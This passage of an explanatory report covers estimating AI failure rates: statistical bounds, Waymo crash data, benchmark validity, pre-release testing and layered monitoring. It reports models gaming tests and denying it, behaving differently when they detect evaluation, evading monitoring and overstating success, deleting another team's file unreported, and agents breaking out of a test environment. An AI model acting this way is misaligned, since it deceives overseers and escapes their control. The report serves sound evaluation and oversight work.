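After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 30 per 100,000 tasks. At a million tasks a month, that could mean up to 300 unauthorised payments a month, 30 times the company's limit. To lower the bound to 1 per 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 tests without a failure.

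The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 1 in 20 such test runs would come out clean. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. That chance would also depend on what the company had reason to believe before the test.

A good agent may well fail this test. If its true rate of unauthorised payments is half the limit, it has a 78% chance of making at least one in 300,000 tasks. The company can expect a test with no failures only if the agent's true rate is far below the limit. With one failure, the company needs about 474,000 tests in total to reach the same conclusion, and with two it needs about 630,000.

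After launch, the agent handles 300,000 tasks in nine days, so evidence builds up quickly if somebody finds the unauthorised payments. Monthly counts still vary by chance. An agent with an underlying rate of exactly 10 unauthorised payments a month would make between 4 and 17 in nearly every month, and would break the limit of "fewer than 10" in just over half of all months. To stay within the limit in 19 months out of 20, it would need an underlying rate of about 5.

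### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes the trials are independent. Suppose the 10,000 tests are 100 written scenarios, each run 100 times. If the agent does much the same thing each time it runs a given scenario, the company has effectively tested only 100 cases, and the bound is closer to 3 in 100 than to 3 in 10,000.

It also assumes that the tests resemble use. In the earlier example, the slow payment ledger caused 50 double refunds a month among the 1,000 customers who returned a parcel and wrote to the agent on the same day. A random sample of 10,000 real tasks would include about ten such customers and would miss the fault 61% of the time. A sample of 300,000 would produce about 15 double refunds and almost certainly reveal the fault. But no number of tests will reveal it if the ledger in the test environment is always up to date. Replaying past conversations can make tests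 more realistic, although a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay about a charity's AI agent, distinguishes four claims people make after 10,000 clean tests: they saw no failure, the agent passed the tests, it will not fail in use, and it cannot fail. The rule of three helps with the third claim if its assumptions hold, but it never supports the fourth. To claim that failure is impossible, the company needs a control, such as a payment tool that cannot send money to a new account.

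A deliberate attacker violates both assumptions. A thief chooses words to defeat the agent, reuses whatever works and may share it. A trick that never appears in 300,000 ordinary tasks could appear in 500 the day after somebody posts it online. Even a thief who guesses at random is more likely to succeed with more attempts, since the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. After 10,000 tests without a failure, p could still be 3 in 10,000, and at that rate a thief who tries 10,000 times has a 95% chance of being paid at least once.

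The company should therefore measure how much effort a successful attack takes. It can hire skilled testers and report how many hours or attempts they need to extract a payment, and how much money they can take before somebody stops the testers. These figures also go out of date as attackers learn, but they don't depend on guessing how many customers will be thieves.

### Crashes per mile

Among deployed AI systems, self-driving cars have the most thorough public record of harm as a rate. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND Corporation, applied the no-failure formula to them. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more than that, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at 25 miles per hour, would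 take about 12.5 years.

No fleet is likely to be perfect, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure a similar death rate to within 20%. The same fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, which would take 400 years. Safer cars would take even longer to measure. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury could show that a fleet does no worse on injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

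By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is nearly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but Waymo drove those miles by running a public service. The table compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the five areas where it operates.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
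| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from reports that the US road safety regulator requires. The human figures come from police records in the same counties and exclude freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. That matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco benchmark and 1.95 on the Phoenix one. Waymo also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly 74%.

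Both columns count crashed vehicles, not crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

The serious-injury figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is a large effect even at the low end.

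The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It read the crash reports of several companies and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, about 22% of those on public roads with the automation engaged. On that basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. The overall result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company, because the regulator requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven.

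*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collected the main objections when Waymo had driven 127 million miles. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that this was a higher rate than American drivers' one death per 80 million miles. But two events in 127 million miles are compatible with any rate from 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, a range that easily includes the human rate of 1.25. Raifman and Waymo both accept that the mileage is too small to settle the question. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that it will take about 2 billion miles.

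Koopman also objected that Waymo drives about half of its California miles without passengers, so fewer people are in its cars to be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, inside its car or not, and that airbags open whether or not the car is occupied. Since airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, empty seats cannot explain most of the difference. Other critics pointed out that Waymo mostly drives on slow streets, but the benchmark excludes freeways too. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wanted the company to disclose how much its remote staff contribute. Their help belongs in Waymo's safety record because they are part of the system, but that record would then be weak evidence about a service with fewer remote staff.

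The objection about software is harder to answer. Waymo updates its software often and pools the miles of every version, so a good average could hide a bad recent release. Koopman would "reset the odometer" after each major update. Waymo replies that splitting the data would leave too little to draw conclusions from. That is true for deaths, but injuries are common enough to compare. At the rates in the table, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes in 5 million miles and Waymo would have three or four, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could publish an injury rate for each major version within weeks of releasing it.

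Some researchers also distrust figures that a company calculates about itself. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who could think of no obvious crash data that Waymo was withholding but would have preferred outsiders to do more of the analysis. The insurance institute has since done some of it. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers at avoiding injuries on city streets without snow, but nobody knows yet whether they do better at avoiding deaths.

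### Does the score measure safety?

Most published safety figures for language models are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A crash is clearly a harm, but it is less clear what a high benchmark score means.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability. They combined the results of standard capability tests into one overall score for each of dozens of language models. Scores on many safety benchmarks followed this capability score closely, including those on popular tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge. A developer could therefore improve these safety scores just by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to. Scores for social bias had much less to do with capability, and more capable models did worse on a test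 of hazardous knowledge, where knowing less counts as safer.

The way a benchmark calculates its score can determine how closely the score follows capability. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also improves when the model gets more answers right, and it followed capability closely, while a measure of calibration error alone did not.

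A close correlation with capability undermines the claim that safety work improved a benchmark score, but the benchmark can still be useful. A more capable refund agent may well misread fewer orders, which benefits the company's customers whatever the cause. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, since random numbers wouldn't correlate with capability either.

The study compared models that are now far behind the best, and later evidence suggests that the relationship depends on the task. In the 2026 experiments on teams of agents, the most capable of five Claude models lost the most from working in a team on the sepsis task and the least on the news recommender. Doubt has also grown about whether models have learned the tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which are meant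 to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game them. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the same criticism of government oversight that relies on benchmarks.

The most direct way to check a score is to test whether it predicts harm in use. The refund company could score ten versions of its agent before release and see whether those with better scores made fewer unauthorised payments after release. A developer of a general-purpose model would first have to count harms across thousands of uses, and few developers have the data to do this.

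### When a measure becomes a target

People who are rewarded for a number find ways to improve it without improving the thing it stands for. Economists call this Goodhart's law. If the refund company ties its managers' bonuses to reducing unauthorised payments per task, a manager can loosen the refund rules so that more payments count as authorised. The manager can also split long conversations into several "tasks", which enlarges the denominator, or set the agent to refuse customers whose claims are doubtful, some of whom are owed money.

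Picking the best of several test results can make a measure less reliable, even when everyone is honest. Suppose engineers build 20 versions of the agent, each with a true rate of 30 failures per 100,000 tasks, and test each on 10,000 tasks. Each version has only a 5% chance of showing no failures, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will. If the engineers release that version and report its record, the rule of three no longer applies, because they chose the version for a result that was due to chance. The rule would apply again if they retested that version on 10,000 new tasks.

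Training on the tests does more lasting damage. When engineers correct the agent on every test it fails, it learns to handle those cases, and its score then overstates how well it handles others. The company can slow this by keeping some tests secret from the people who build the agent and replacing them regularly. It can also pair each measure with a second one that gets worse when the agent takes the obvious shortcut to improve the first. For example, an agent that refuses every refund would make no unauthorised payments, but it would do badly on the company's second claim, which covers refunds that the company owes but fails to pay. Staff who earn nothing from a good result should decide which payments count as unauthorised in the rate.

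### Risks with no past frequency

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. That figure is a judgement, because there is no series of past cases from which to calculate a rate. No AI catastrophe killed thousands of people in the four years between the launch of ChatGPT and late 2026, but that record is of little help in estimating the risk. Even if each year were an independent trial of the same system, the rule of three would allow a rate as high as three catastrophes every four years. The systems also change so much from year to year that the early years are weak evidence about the next one. For extinction, any record people can examine will show no cases, because nobody would survive to record one.

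Cotra argues that researchers have no agreed way to measure how likely more capable AI systems are to work against human control, and that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the coming months. A developer that published a figure such as "0.01% a year" would be giving an opinion rather than a measurement.

Older industries set some safety limits that are too strict to check by counting failures. Showing that an aircraft suffers fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without one. Engineers instead measure how often the parts fail and work out which combinations of failures would bring the aircraft down. Waymo has similarly gathered evidence about deaths without waiting for them to happen. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing one of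 the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran the study itself, and a simulation can leave out whatever its designers did not think of.

A developer worried about losing control of its coding agents can likewise measure the steps that would have to come before that. It can count how often agents try to exceed their permissions, plant harmful actions in ordinary work to see how many the monitors miss, and pay testers to try to break out of the restricted environment. Each measurement gives a count of failures out of a known total, and the rule of three applies under the same assumptions as before.

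The results are hard to combine. Suppose an agent attempts something forbidden in 1 task out of 10,000, the monitor misses 1 attempt in 10, and the access controls fail against 1 in 100. If these failures are independent, 1 task in 10 million ends in an uncontrolled action. But they may not be independent, because an agent capable enough to get past the access controls may also know how to avoid the monitor. If every attempt that gets past the access controls also escapes the monitor, the rate is 1 in a million, ten times as high. To narrow that range, the developer has to test both safeguards against the same attempts.

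## Estimating failure rates before release

A company about to release a new version of its AI system has no failures from real use to count, so it has to predict them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) groups OpenAI's methods into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The monitoring group includes deployment simulation, which replays past real conversations with a new model to estimate how it will behave after release. Researchers have also proposed ways to extrapolate from small tests to failures too rare to appear in them. These methods give the model different inputs, and how closely the results match the failure rate in use depends largely on those inputs.

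### Fixed scenarios

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the checks on a task while defeating its purpose. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

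A gap this wide probably reflects a real difference between the models. A company choosing between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash for similar work should expect more cheating from Gemini. But the rates don't predict how often either model would cheat at that company, because the average gives every scenario equal weight. A score of 0.8% could mean that a model cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. In 100,000 real tasks, that model would cheat about twice if the situation came up in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and about 2,000 times if it came up in 1 of every 10.

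The wording of a test can also greatly change the measured failure rate. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The models cheated 33.0% of the time with ordinary instructions and 8.5% with the strictest warning against cheating, although warnings made four of the models cheat more. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play chess with instructions that called the game a test of "your ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of ability as what the model can work out for itself, it used the engine in none of 5 games. Five games are enough to rule out only rates above 45%, but the drop is too large to be explained by chance, so the original test had partly measured how the model interpreted an ambiguous phrase.

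Testers also have to recognise cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) points out that human reviewers and AI judges can both be unreliable, and builds detectable shortcuts into the tasks so that a program can count each use. Testers cannot rely on asking the models whether they cheated. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

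A failure rate estimated for one agent may not hold for a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that cheating on small tasks is a warning of more serious cheating. That is plausible, but a low rate of cheating on small tasks would not show that a model is safe on larger ones. Data from real use are better evidence. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating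 success, each in about 2% of sessions. To predict those rates from test scenarios, a developer would need to know how often each scenario arises in real use.

### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition test awareness or evaluation awareness. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured it in several ways for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In one, a separate copy of the model read transcripts and classified each as a test or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of standard tests. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

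The researchers also used AI monitors to search the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The monitors found mentions of being tested in 26.8% of tests for scheming, which check whether a model secretly works against its developers, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. They found reasoning about graders or oversight in 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of the tests for reward hacking, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

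The problem is worse in newer models. The publication Transformer reports that signs of test awareness appeared much more often in GPT-6 Astra's output than in GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though Astra writes down less of its reasoning. Astra's true rate of test awareness may therefore be higher still. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

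Test awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, and correct and wrong descriptions of the purpose had opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the purpose. A developer therefore can't correct a score by subtracting a fixed amount for test awareness.

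### Attackers and rare failures

Adversarial testing is not designed to resemble ordinary use. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get AI models to break their rules. They succeeded in 2.8% of attempts, although only about a quarter of them ever succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least resistant. These tests help a company compare models and find weaknesses before criminals do. To estimate monthly failures from the success rates, the company would also need to know how many attackers to expect and how hard they will try.

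Williams and colleagues attempted a conversion of this kind using difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. For each type of misbehaviour, they related three earlier models' failure rates on the prompts to their failure rates in use, then applied that relationship to GPT-5.4. The new model made no mistakes on the prompts about non-violent crime, so they forecast 0.7 failures per 100,000 responses. The rate in use was 11.4, because GPT-5.4 had learned to handle the old failures but people kept finding others.

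Another method is to test risky cases more often than they occur in use, then adjust the result for how often they do occur. Suppose 1% of refund requests are risky because the customer names a new bank account or claims that a manager has approved the refund. The refund company tests its agent on 30,000 such requests and finds no unauthorised payments. By the rule of three, the failure rate among risky requests is below 1 in 10,000, so these requests add at most 0.1 unauthorised payments per 100,000 tasks overall. A random sample would need 3 million tasks to include as many risky requests.

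The other 99% of requests, the ordinary ones, still need testing. Even if the company also runs 30,000 of those without a failure, they could still add 9.9 unauthorised payments per 100,000 tasks, about ten times the limit. The method saves work only if the company has another reason to trust the system with ordinary requests, such as a payment tool that blocks most ways of mishandling them.

Extrapolation goes further by estimating the rates of failures that no test has produced. A developer can sometimes calculate how likely a model is to fail on a given prompt without waiting for it to fail. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts would cause a failure once in a million runs, the worst of 1,000 once in 100,000 runs, and the worst of 10,000 once in 10,000 runs. If that trend continues, the worst of a million prompts would cause a failure once in 100 runs. Williams and colleagues cite several papers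 on estimating rare failures, including *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* by Jones and colleagues, and suggest that future simulations could oversample risky cases in the way described above. However, a failure with a different cause need not follow the trend. For example, the refund company's slow ledger causes double refunds even when the model responds perfectly to every prompt.

### Replaying real conversations

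Deployment simulation starts from what users have actually asked. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, pick a user's message in each and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have an AI judge count each known kind, using instructions that stay fixed from then on. The resulting rate is the forecast.
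5. After release, count the same things in real conversations with the new model and compare.

Because the sample is random, each kind of request appears about as often as it did in recent use. Replayed conversations also contain few signs that the model is being tested. When the researchers repeated their test-awareness check on them, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

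They tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The sample left out business customers, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including producing hateful content and inventing web search results.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

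### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. The paper's figures for GPT-5.4 alone give the same median. However, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 would also have given a median error of about 1.5.

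The table shows five of the 20 categories, in failures per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning says is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

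Simulation did best where behaviour changed a lot, as it did for tool results. Nine of the categories also had a set of difficult prompts for comparison. Across the three new releases, the real rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Simulation was right in all five cases where only one method was right. Three of those five concerned extremist content, where no model failed on any of the difficult prompts, so those prompts could not show a change. With small changes included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

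Simulation's advantage over assuming no change was weaker. For GPT-5.4, simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error on the registered measure was slightly larger (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer cannot know in advance which categories will change that much. Simulation also beat the rates predicted from difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories. The team does not count this as confirmation, since it had corrected errors in its data after seeing the outcomes, although both corrections made simulation look worse.

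The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted that this would become rarer, but it became three times as common, and their forecast was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release, so that any gap between the replay and real use had to come from the replay itself. Flaws in the replay explained most of the large errors. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model on different software from the live service, which they have since fixed.

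The third step, searching for new kinds of misbehaviour, would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. The researchers know of no other new kind of misbehaviour that appeared in ChatGPT during this period. One success with a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence that the search would find others.

The comparison is also a weak test of whether the judge counts correctly. If the judge misses half the hateful responses, the forecast and the measured rate will both be half the true rate, and the forecast will still look accurate. For some categories, the judge also relies on the model's written reasoning to determine intent, and future models may not reveal their intent there.

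### Agents and simulated tools

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one session to read files, run programs or contact other services. By the time a developer replays the session with an unreleased model, many of those files and services will have changed. Giving the model access to the live versions could cause the harm the developer wants to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex. The imitating model had access to the original session, a searchable database of past tool responses, and read-only online services. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time. A separate judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information,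 the judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give.

The judge and the imitating model were both based on GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might notice differences that the judge missed. Comparing failure rates in the replay with known rates is a better check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real use.

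The method is least reliable when the new model does something that the old one didn't. If the old agent read a file and the new one tries to delete it, the original session has no record of a response to the deletion, so the imitating model has to make one up. An error there can change everything the agent does next. Recorded sessions do preserve some faults, such as a brief service outage, which are useful because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave.

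OpenAI has since used the method on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

### A version that outsiders can run

Only developers have recent private conversations to replay. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use.

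The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about three. In the main paper, which covers three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. Tests with WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although the models in the original conversations had never done it.

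Estimates based on WildChat had errors about 37 times as large for behaviour involving tools and long tasks as for other categories. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Sample size was also a limit, since by the rule of three a sample of 100,000 responses can easily miss failures rarer than about 3 per 100,000.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies by having GPT-5.4 judge their responses to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings of those models agreed closely. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because everyday misbehaviour is a good guide to more serious misbehaviour or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday failures too. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour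 OpenAI's models.

### Could simulation support the refund claim?

OpenAI says that its experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The refund company's limit of 1 unauthorised payment per 100,000 tasks is close to that, but the company can measure rarer failures by replaying more tasks. Suppose it tests a new version of its agent before release by replaying 300,000 of last month's million tasks. If the new version makes no unauthorised payments, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 per 100,000 on the rate of such payments for tasks like these.

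That bound applies to the replay, which may understate the failure rate in use. If it understates the rate by a factor of 1.5, the company would need about 450,000 tasks without a failure to support the same bound in use. If the factor is 21, as with calculator hacking, it would need 6.3 million, more than six months of requests. The company can estimate the factor by replaying tasks with the current version and comparing the rate of unauthorised payments with the rate it has already counted in use. But if there were only eight such payments last month, chance could easily hide a twofold error.

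If the company replays old requests against today's payment ledger, the double refunds caused by the overnight delay will not appear. The replay has to show the agent the ledger as it stood when the customer wrote. Whoever counts the failures then needs the updated ledger, because a double refund looks like any other refund in the transcript.

Customers in a replay can't react to the new version either. If it turns down a thief's first story, the real thief would try another. In early experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but that result may not apply here, because most ChatGPT users aren't trying to trick it into giving them money. Before the agent's first launch, the company would have a bigger problem, because it could replay only conversations with its clerks.

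Simulation could still disprove the claim cheaply. If the new version makes 5 unauthorised payments per 100,000 tasks, a faithful replay of 300,000 tasks would produce about 15. A replay with none would be good evidence about how the new version handles customers who behave as they did last month, provided the company had checked the replay against real results. To guard against thieves, the company would still need adversarial tests and a limit on what the payment tool can do.

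### Failures that tests before release cannot catch

Some failures are too rare to find reliably in any test of practical size. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. More computing power would help with those failures, but not with ones whose causes don't exist yet. After release, people find new uses for a model and connect it to new tools, and attackers learn which attacks work. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work after a large jump in what a model can do.

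Testing just before release can also come too late, because AI companies use new models internally, sometimes long before the public can. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

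OpenAI had a similar experience with a model trained to work on long tasks. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sessions before restoring access.

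## Monitoring the system in use

Once the refund agent is paying real customers, the company has to find unauthorised payments rather than predict what people will ask or how many will cheat. Customers won't report many of these payments, because thieves and people who got the same refund twice have good reason to keep quiet. The company therefore needs a monitor, a program or person that examines what the system does and flags possible failures. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and that researchers do not yet understand their limits well.

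### What can be observed

| Evidence | What it shows in the refund service | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What the customer asked for and attached | Whether the customer's story is true |
| Outputs | What the agent told the customer | Whether the agent did what it said |
| Tool calls | The amount, order and account of each payment | Why the agent made the payment |
| Written reasoning | The rule or fact the agent appears to have relied on | Anything the model worked out without writing it down |
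| Internal activity | Patterns that accompanied earlier failures | Failures that nobody has yet linked to a pattern |
| Effects in the world | Where the money went and whether the parcel turned up | Anything that happens too late or that nobody reports |

A double refund caused by the slow ledger shows up only in the next day's records. A model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it turns an input into an output, is available sooner but is much harder to interpret. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to recognise patterns in those numbers that tend to accompany a known problem.

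A monitor can also miss misuse if it checks too little activity at once. If it checks one task at a time, a thief who reports ten $60 parcels missing looks like ten honest customers. OpenAI describes a similar problem with ChatGPT, where signs that people may harm themselves or others can be spread over many messages. It has tested "safety summaries" to help the model recognise these signs.

Often nobody can see all six kinds of evidence. If the refund company rents its model from a developer, the company has the ledger but not the model's internal activity, and the developer cannot see the ledger. The essay *Rogue AI Agents* points out that such a customer has to trust the developer to monitor the internal activity.

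### Layers of review

Reading every task closely would be slow and expensive, so operators usually arrange monitors in layers. A check that takes little compute runs on every task, a more capable model reviews what the check flags, and people investigate the cases that remain. Somebody should also read a random sample of the unflagged tasks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's internal agents. The system starts with probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI also audits current traffic and tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

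Suppose the refund company's cheap check flags 95% of unauthorised payments and 2% of harmless tasks. The more capable model then reads about 20,000 tasks a month instead of a million. If it flags 95% of the unauthorised payments among them and 5% of the harmless tasks, together the two checks catch about 90% of unauthorised payments (0.95 × 0.95) and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless tasks (0.02 × 0.05).

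*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategy called defence in depth, in which one safeguard may still stop a harm that gets past another. A chain of reviews doesn't offer this protection, because the later reviewers see only what the first check flags. They can remove its false alarms but can't recover the failures it missed. To guard against those failures, the company needs a safeguard that acts on every payment, such as the cap in the payment tool.

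### Nine real alerts in a thousand

Four quantities describe how well a monitor works. Coverage is the share of the system's activity that it examines. The detection rate is the share of failures that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags. Delay is the time from a failure to the alert.

At 1 failure per 100,000 tasks, a million tasks a month contain 10 unauthorised payments. A monitor that examines every task and detects 90% of failures flags 9 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless tasks, it produces another 1,000 alerts. The company gets about 1,009 alerts a month, and about one in 112 is for an actual unauthorised payment.

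The false-alarm rate largely determines how many people the company has to employ. The table assumes that a reviewer needs ten minutes per alert.

| False-alarm rate | Real alerts a month | False alerts a month | Share of alerts that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 1,668 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 18 |

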